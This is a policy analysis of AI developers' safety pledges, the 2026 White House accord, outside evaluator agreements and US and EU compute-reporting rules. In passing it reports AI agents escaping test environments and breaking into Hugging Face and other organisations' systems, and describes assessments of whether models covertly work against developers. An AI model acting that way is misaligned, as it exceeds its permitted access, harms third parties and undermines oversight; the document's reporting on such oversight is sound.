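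Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, where a pause would set Anthropic back the most. The bar for "highly capable" is also very high, since the model must be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

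Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals on which it will grade itself. The goals are not binding, and outside experts must review the risk reports only in certain circumstances. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026. The last, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the appendix on competitors.

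Critics disagree with Anthropic partly about what it had promised. Williams and Freund point out that older versions of the policy contained an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. So the promise to pause had always been conditional. Before the rewrite, Anthropic began with strict safeguards that it might relax if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

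Few people seem to have read the footnote that way. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Karnofsky's concession.

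Williams and Freund at first opposed the change but came to mildly favour it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny, while publishing a report that admits to high risk will not. A real pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what it will do to a promise it would break. How bad the change is therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. If it would not have, the change did little harm beyond losing the public's trust.

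The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, whose commitment to withhold a model includes no exception for what competitors do. But the text also lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did at length.

### How other companies treat their rivals

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had made them depend on competitors. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Stelling and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry.

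The wording of a threshold can have this effect without mentioning rivals. Meta bases its thresholds on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk. If a competitor releases a model that can help carry out an attack, an equally capable model from Meta might no longer uniquely enable that attack. Meta could then conclude that its model was below the threshold, even though it would give attackers another source of help. OpenAI's threshold for novices avoids this problem because it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when rivals release new models.

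By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these statements were all heavily conditional. A pause would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. By contrast, each company had promised in Seoul to stop based on its own assessment.

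### The Chinese industry's pledge and the Hiroshima reports

Chinese developers made their own pledge, the AI Safety Commitments, in December 2024. It mirrors the Seoul commitments, according to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Like the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, these developers have published little work to show for their pledge. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that none of the three Chinese companies it graded (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) had published a safety framework. This doesn't prove that they have no safeguards. Chinese companies are subject to a mixture of national laws, local rules and technical standards, and have less reason than American ones to explain themselves in voluntary documents.

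The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of large democracies started in 2023 under Japan's presidency, is less demanding than the Seoul commitments and has attracted more organisations. It produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy organisation, has run a reporting framework in which organisations answer questions about how they carry out those actions, including how they assess risks and report incidents. Participants don't have to set a threshold or promise to withhold a model. The OECD publishes their answers in full without reviewing or verifying them.

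OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced a first round of 19 organisations, and the number grew to 25 by the end of 2025. By late November 2026 the public register contained 60 reports from 44 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have each reported twice, but Meta and xAI do not appear in the register. Other participants include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, so the total is a poor measure of how many developers of advanced AI take part.

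Readers can also use the register to compare pledges with published reports. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the framework, partly to attract smaller companies, and OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete a report with it. The OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September. By late November, about 20 of them had a 2026 report in the register, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. Of the others that had pledged, Mistral had no report and Amazon had published none since October 2025. Some organisations may be late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. Several that were not on the list, including Anthropic and Hitachi, also reported.

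## The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The name reflects Trump's order, issued the same day, that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Like the White House commitments of 2023, the accord has no legal force. The 2023 commitments mostly concerned what companies should test and publish, whereas the accord concerns who checks, inside and outside the company, that the safeguards work. SaferAI's grading showed that few companies had covered such checks well in their safety frameworks.

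### The signatories and the incidents of summer 2026

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. All six had already made the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and executives of Palantir and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments.

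Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had repeatedly accessed computers without permission. In July a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Mascellino reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test, and that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. Some of these incidents began with an outside tester. OpenAI explained that Irregular, a firm that runs cybersecurity tests on its models, had meant to isolate them from the internet, but a set-up mistake gave them access. The accord relies on outside evaluators, and these incidents show that careless outside testing can cause harm.

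### The four parts and their deadlines

The accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord contained no dates. The administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December, and CNA reported that the White House then announced some dates.

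| Part | What the company promises | Date announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
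| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Have directors oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of these deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, so it is too early to say who has met them. The board committee is also supposed to review the company's compliance with the accord. Although the accord includes outside checking, the company's own directors judge whether it has complied overall.

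The accord has no penalties. It doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, and in this respect it is weaker than the 2023 commitments, under which companies promised public reports on their models. A company could receive a damning audit, fix the problem, tell nobody, and still comply with the accord. The signatories promise to remedy problems but set no deadline, and unlike in Seoul, they don't promise to withhold a model in the meantime.

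The accord also has no rule on who may audit. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, pointed out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two developers could therefore fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was auditing, or agree a scope that left out the main risks. Desai's company sells AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is plain from the accord's text. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they may yet close this gap.

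### OpenAI's four assessors

The accord calls only for "independent assessments", although the journalist Sanger (2026) wrote that it went beyond the 2023 commitments because companies had agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The promise to embed experts comes from separate pledges made earlier that month. Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with roughly an employee's access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

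On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table draws on that article, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and the announcements that the blogger thezvi quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

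| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, code and monitoring records | OpenAI agrees the questions, chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success | Saved versions of the model, and records of what it did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is still under discussion |
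| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety documents | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own tools | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

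Apollo's terms show how much an assessor can report. It will publish two reports setting out its methods, conclusions and the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Under tighter rules for interviews, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo can therefore publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI has considerable control over how much of the evidence readers see.

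All this falls well short of employee-level access. thezvi notes that the engagements are short, that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. Neither they nor Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, is neutral, but the published terms support their main point. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow, so it could still keep the pledge.

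The agreements improve on OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but on narrower terms. When METR (2025) reviewed the company's safety tests for an open model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. After the Hugging Face incident, outside investigators spent a total of six days at the company, whereas Apollo will have four months. It is hard to say how much of this change the accord caused, because Altman had made his more demanding pledge before the accord existed, and the summer's incidents had put OpenAI under pressure to admit outsiders anyway.

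It is also uncertain whether the agreements satisfy the accord. The accord calls for an outsider to assess whether a company's controls work, and those controls extend to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment, or whether models do what their developers intend. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, would probably come closest to what the accord describes, but METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on its scope. The accord doesn't specify how many of the controls an assessor must examine, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have complied.

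The independence of the assessors raises similar doubts. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. This removes one reason to please developers, but METR still depends on them for access. Goodfire has a closer relationship with OpenAI. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. A stricter rule on who may audit might exclude Goodfire, but the accord has no such rule.

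### What the other signatories have done

Anthropic has given METR considerably more access than OpenAI has. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content.

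Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for external evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access. METR is in the top tier, and Anthropic's other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A count of companies with an external evaluator would not show the difference between METR's and SecureBio's arrangements.

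The negotiations also suggest that outside assessment carries a commercial risk for developers. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. That risk is hard to avoid because details of how a company trains its models can matter both to rivals and to anyone assessing the models' safety. An evaluator who sees nothing commercially sensitive may also miss the most important evidence.

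In August, a month before the accord, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) at Google published *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, which announced a trial that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models. The trial can't be a response to the accord, and making tests more trustworthy is not the same as having an auditor examine a company's controls. xAI has given METR access to its models for research and evaluation. The 31 December deadline will be the first clear test of whether xAI, Meta and Nvidia keep their promise to hire an auditor.

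### A repeat of 2023 or a first step

Critics think the government has already tried this approach. Sanger wrote that the accord closely echoed the 2023 commitments, and that the warning systems companies had built since then had failed by the companies' own account. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told him that the Biden administration had known voluntary pledges would not be enough and had followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Buchanan, who has consulted for Anthropic, thinks the case for federal action is now even clearer. Signatories averaged only about half the available points when scored on the earlier pledges, which gives his view some support.

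David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, defended the accord by saying that the companies were accepting responsibility for their products, which he considered far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories include most of the leading American developers, and a stricter text might have attracted fewer of them. But domestic law, Buchanan's point of comparison, is a more realistic alternative than the treaty Sacks describes. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Congress is considering a bill with many of the same principles and that several states have passed laws of their own. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn its measures into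 law over time.

It is also unclear how much the accord adds to what companies were already doing. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have internal safety teams, and OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. For such companies, the first, second and fourth parts may require little more than new paperwork. The external auditor is probably the biggest change, but it is also the least defined part of the accord. The promise to set standards together creates a new legal risk, because competitors who coordinate can break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development.

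Even a well-run audit might not reveal much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the test setting. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An auditor who meets the December deadline will face the same problems, so hiring one is not strong evidence that a company's models are safe.

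### Broken promises as consumer deception

The accord isn't legally enforceable, but a company that misleads the public about how it keeps the accord could still break the law. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. Under a 1983 policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. A company may not falsely tell customers that it has an auditor, for example, even if no law requires it to have one.

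The commission has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then allowing others to see it. Facebook settled under a 2012 order that governed its later conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

The same reasoning would work best against a specific, false claim about AI safety. For example, a developer might tell business customers in February 2027 that an independent auditor has confirmed that its controls work, when the auditor examined only one of them. Customers choosing between AI suppliers could easily rely on that claim. The commission could test it by demanding the audit report and internal emails, whereas researchers such as Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had published.

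Much of the accord would be harder to enforce in this way. Companies promised "robust" controls, and almost any company could argue that its controls met that description. A promise made at a White House ceremony is also less closely tied to a sale than a privacy policy is, so the commission might struggle to show that it affected customers' choices. The December deadlines are somewhat easier to enforce, because a company has either hired an auditor by a given date or it hasn't. But missing a deadline is not in itself deceptive if the company meant to meet it and openly admits that it failed. A company that publicly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, is also in a much stronger legal position than one that quietly breaks it.

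The penalties are limited too. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can order the company to stop and then seek fines if the company disobeys. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the commission's main way of getting money back for customers directly through the courts, leaving it with a slower procedure. These remedies all come after the false claim, and possibly long after a dangerous model is in use. Members of the public can't sue under the Act.

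Enforcement would also depend on an agency whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the administration's AI policy. He might hesitate to accuse a company of breaking an accord that the president had negotiated. But state attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer-protection laws, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its safety record.

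## Reporting training compute to governments

Training compute is a single number, so governments can easily ask for it, whereas most of what developers promised in Washington and Seoul is hard for outsiders to measure. American officials began collecting information about large training projects in January 2024, under an order that President Trump repealed a year later. The EU has required developers to report their training compute since August 2025. The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the accord of September 2026 don't include compute reporting, so almost all the evidence on its adoption comes from legal requirements.

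### Why governments ask for compute

The approximation C = 6ND, with N for parameters and D for training tokens, works even for a model that exists only as a plan. Suppose that a developer plans to train a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, and that the model uses all its parameters on every token:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the training run would not have triggered a report in the United States. The example is close to the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Meta's 2024 paper.

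Compute can also be counted from the hardware. The same run takes 25 million chip-hours on chips that average 4 × 10^14 operations a second. According to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the Commission's guidance covers both methods. An official who has both figures can compare them and ask about any large mismatch.

Neither method requires anyone to open the model or see its training data. But compute is much less informative than a good test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to the harm it will do. The paper therefore opposes using compute thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes a more modest use for them, as an initial filter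 to identify models that deserve closer examination.

### Where the count goes wrong

The formula described language model training well in 2022, but it now misses more of the computation. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model has to produce many attempts at a task before it can learn from their scores. Producing each token takes about 2N operations, and learning from it takes about 6N more. If the developer in the example put another 5 × 10^12 tokens through this process, it would use an additional 8 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a calculation based only on the original training text would miss almost a third of it.

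Whether the extra compute counts depends on the legal definition. The AI Act uses the cumulative total, which under its recitals (the passages that explain the law's aims) includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The proposed American rule applied to any single "training run" above 10^26 operations. Its definition of training covered reinforcement learning, but it did not clearly require companies to add separate runs together. A company that spent 8 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run was reportable, although the model took 1.3 × 10^26 in total.

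Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates a bigger gap. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10^13 tokens generated by the 400-billion-parameter model. Generating the text takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24. Even if both are counted, the total is 9.2 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, although the small model may have learned many of the large one's skills. The total leaves out the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model.

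The European Commission has partly closed this gap. Its guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the initial large training run as part of the same model's life, and they mention distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends. If a company distills its own model, the smaller version may therefore already be covered. But according to the Commission, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

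Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. Many recent models reason at length before answering, and they often do better when they reason for longer. The example model uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to produce 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to produce 100,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, but the reported training compute is the same for both.

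A threshold can catch harmless models too. The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is one sign that a model is general-purpose, but the guidelines describe a speech-transcription model that exceeds it and still doesn't count as general-purpose because it can do only one thing. Progress in training methods causes a different problem, because developers need less compute each year to achieve the same capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* considers replacing raw compute with "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods. Effective compute would track capabilities more closely, but officials could no longer check the figure just by counting chips and hours.

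### The American reporting requirement

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 instructed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could be very good at dangerous tasks such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The department also had to require reports from anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster. The order set the threshold for models at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

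Congress had passed no law requiring such reports from AI developers, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence, and it lets the president demand information for studies of what industry can do. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of weapons and security software would need to build advanced models into their products, so the government had to know which companies were developing such models and how reliable and well protected the models were. The Bureau added that the government also had to prepare for enemies who might use the models to attack.

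The bureau first used a one-off survey, sending mandatory questions on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a proposed rule that would have made the reporting system permanent.

| Step | Deadline |
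|---|---|
| Notify the bureau of large training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Answer the bureau's detailed questions | 30 days |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days |
| Answer follow-up questions | 7 days, unless the bureau extends it |
| Confirm that there is nothing new to report | Each of the seven quarters after a notice |

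A company would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations. It would also have had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and fast enough connections between its machines. A cluster with that maximum, running at 40% of it, would reach the training-run threshold in about 29 days.

The compute figure would have been the least revealing part of the report. The bureau would also have asked how a company protects its training process, who owns and holds the model's weights, and how the company secures them. Companies would have had to share the results of any red-teaming, including tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, finds software flaws or copies itself. Because the rule didn't require any tests, a company that tested thoroughly would have had more to disclose than one that tested little, which would have given companies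 an incentive to test less.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them with ample resources. It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. At an assumed $200 an hour, each company would spend around $67,000 a year, which is trivial compared with a training run costing $100 million. If there were only five companies, each would spend an average of 1,000 hours and $200,000, still a small sum for them.

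The estimate covers paperwork but not the value of the information companies would reveal. The government would learn a good deal about a company's strategy from a notice of runs planned for the next six months, and a description of how the company guards its weights would be useful to a thief. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. This ban keeps the reports from rivals but does not protect companies against a leak or a break-in at the department.

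Soon after the order, Republican critics raised the main legal objection, that Congress had written the Act to secure military supplies and not to regulate AI. The bureau had a reasonable answer, since the Act explicitly allows industry surveys and the rule would only have collected information. That answer was less convincing for tests such as whether a model helps terrorists, which have more to do with public safety than with what industry can supply. Republicans also had a political objection, and in their July 2024 platform they promised to repeal Biden's order on the ground that it hindered innovation.

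Others thought a reporting requirement was not enough. In January 2024 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in *OpenAI and other tech giants*, called it an important step but said that "much more is needed". Under a reporting rule, the government learns about a dangerous model but gains no power to stop its release.

The bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's order that day. Three days later he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered American leadership in AI. The quarterly reporting system never began. Several states have since used the 10^26 figure to define which developers their laws cover.

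Companies reported to the government before the repeal. In October 2024 the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that developers had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. This fits the bureau's account of the January survey. The department gave no names or numbers, so nobody outside the government can calculate what share of eligible companies answered or judge how complete the answers were. Because the survey was mandatory, the answers are weak evidence that companies would have reported voluntarily.

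These early reports probably included few finished models above the threshold. The bureau noted in September 2024 that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind well-known models, later estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, exceeded that level. The federal requirement had been repealed a month before that release, so it ended at about the time models began to exceed its threshold.

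### The EU's duty to notify

The two-week period for notifying the Commission usually starts when a developer learns that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, well before the model does. Developers reserve chips months ahead, so under the guidelines they should estimate a model's total compute before the large training run begins. If the developer in the example settles its plans on 1 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps half a year before anyone can use the model. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the model's compute, because later training could take it over the threshold.

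The notice is short and gives the compute estimate to only two significant figures. It does not have to include the security details or test results that the American rule required. Writing it is probably a few days' work for a company that already plans its training runs carefully. The larger burden is that a company whose model passes the threshold must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

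A developer can avoid those duties by persuading the Commission that its model is an exception. It must submit its arguments with the notice, and it bears the burden of proof. The best argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones, which the developer can support with actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer can't argue that safeguards have made a highly capable model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments and end if it accepts them, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

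This exception is likely to become more important because the threshold is fixed, while the guidelines define high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023 and may be far behind it now, yet its developer must still notify the Commission and argue for the exception. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission has the power to make the change, and its research centre has published an expert report on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). Raising the threshold would spare developers that have fallen behind from having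 to notify, but it could also exempt distilled and heavily optimised models that are more dangerous than their compute suggests.

If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the company. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine such developers up to 3% of global annual turnover for breaching their duties. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is thousands of times the likely cost of writing the notice.

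Outsiders can't tell how many developers have complied. *Article 52* of the law requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. By late 2026 the Commission appeared to have published neither the list nor a count of notifications. The Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has received information from developers and discussed compliance with them. This suggests at least some have notified it.

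Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. This gives a rough idea of how many notifications there might be, but the number could be quite different. Some of those models are not on sale in the EU, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released there before August 2025. Many new models have also passed the threshold since Epoch's count.

There is better evidence on a related duty, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, because outsiders can count the summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found 39 summaries and identified 20 models that seemed to lack one. If the group's list is right, about two-thirds of the expected summaries existed when enforcement began. Later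 that month, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries or joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The share of developers that have notified the Commission of their compute could be higher or lower than two-thirds. It could easily be higher because a notice is shorter than a summary of training data, reveals less to copyright holders who might sue, and stays confidential. But it could be lower because the larger developers, which are the most likely to pass the threshold, may be less willing to report. An AI Office official complained in March 2026 that they had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller developers had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

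### What developers disclose voluntarily

Leading developers used to publish their training compute routinely. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the training compute, model size and hardware, citing competition and safety. Since then, the most detailed disclosures have tended to come from developers that let others download their models, such as Meta with Llama 3.1. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the size of its V3 model, the amount of training text and the chip-hours used. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

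The broadest measure of disclosure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, also suggests a decline. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile it by scoring developers on what they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. The researchers also changed some questions and added companies between editions, so the fall in the average does not measure the change at any particular developer. The score also covers transparency in general, not just compute. Still, the fall is consistent with the history of individual companies, and the index offers no evidence that the new legal duties have encouraged developers to publish their compute figures.

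Epoch AI's estimates fill part of the gap, but they become less certain as companies publish less. Anyone can calculate the training compute of a model like DeepSeek-V3 from published figures. When a developer publishes nothing, researchers have to infer the compute from clues such as the size of the company's clusters or the model's performance. Although an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three can still show how fast the industry is growing, it can't show whether a model near a legal threshold exceeds it.

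Developers plausibly have a commercial reason to keep compute secret, because a rival that knows a model's compute and performance can tell how efficient the developer's methods are. A confidential report to a government avoids most of this problem. Developers that don't publish their compute figures could therefore comply with the EU's reporting duty with little commercial harm, as long as they trust the Commission to keep the figures secret.

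### Reporting by cloud providers

So far the government's information has come from the developer, which has reasons to understate its compute or interpret the rules in its own favor. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the companies that supply computing power as a second source. Banks already do something similar when they check their customers' identities, keep records and refuse suspicious payments. Under the proposal, compute providers would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what developers report, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules.

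Providers already hold much of the information. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the example run's 25 million chip-hours would cost $50 million, and a customer with a bill that large is easy to find. To calculate the compute used, the provider would need more than the bill. If each chip could perform at most 10^15 operations a second, 25 million chip-hours could yield up to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider would need data on how much of that capacity the customer used to arrive at 3.6 × 10^25. It would also need to know whether the customer was training a model or running one for its users. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably work out both from billing records and basic technical data, without reading the customer's code.

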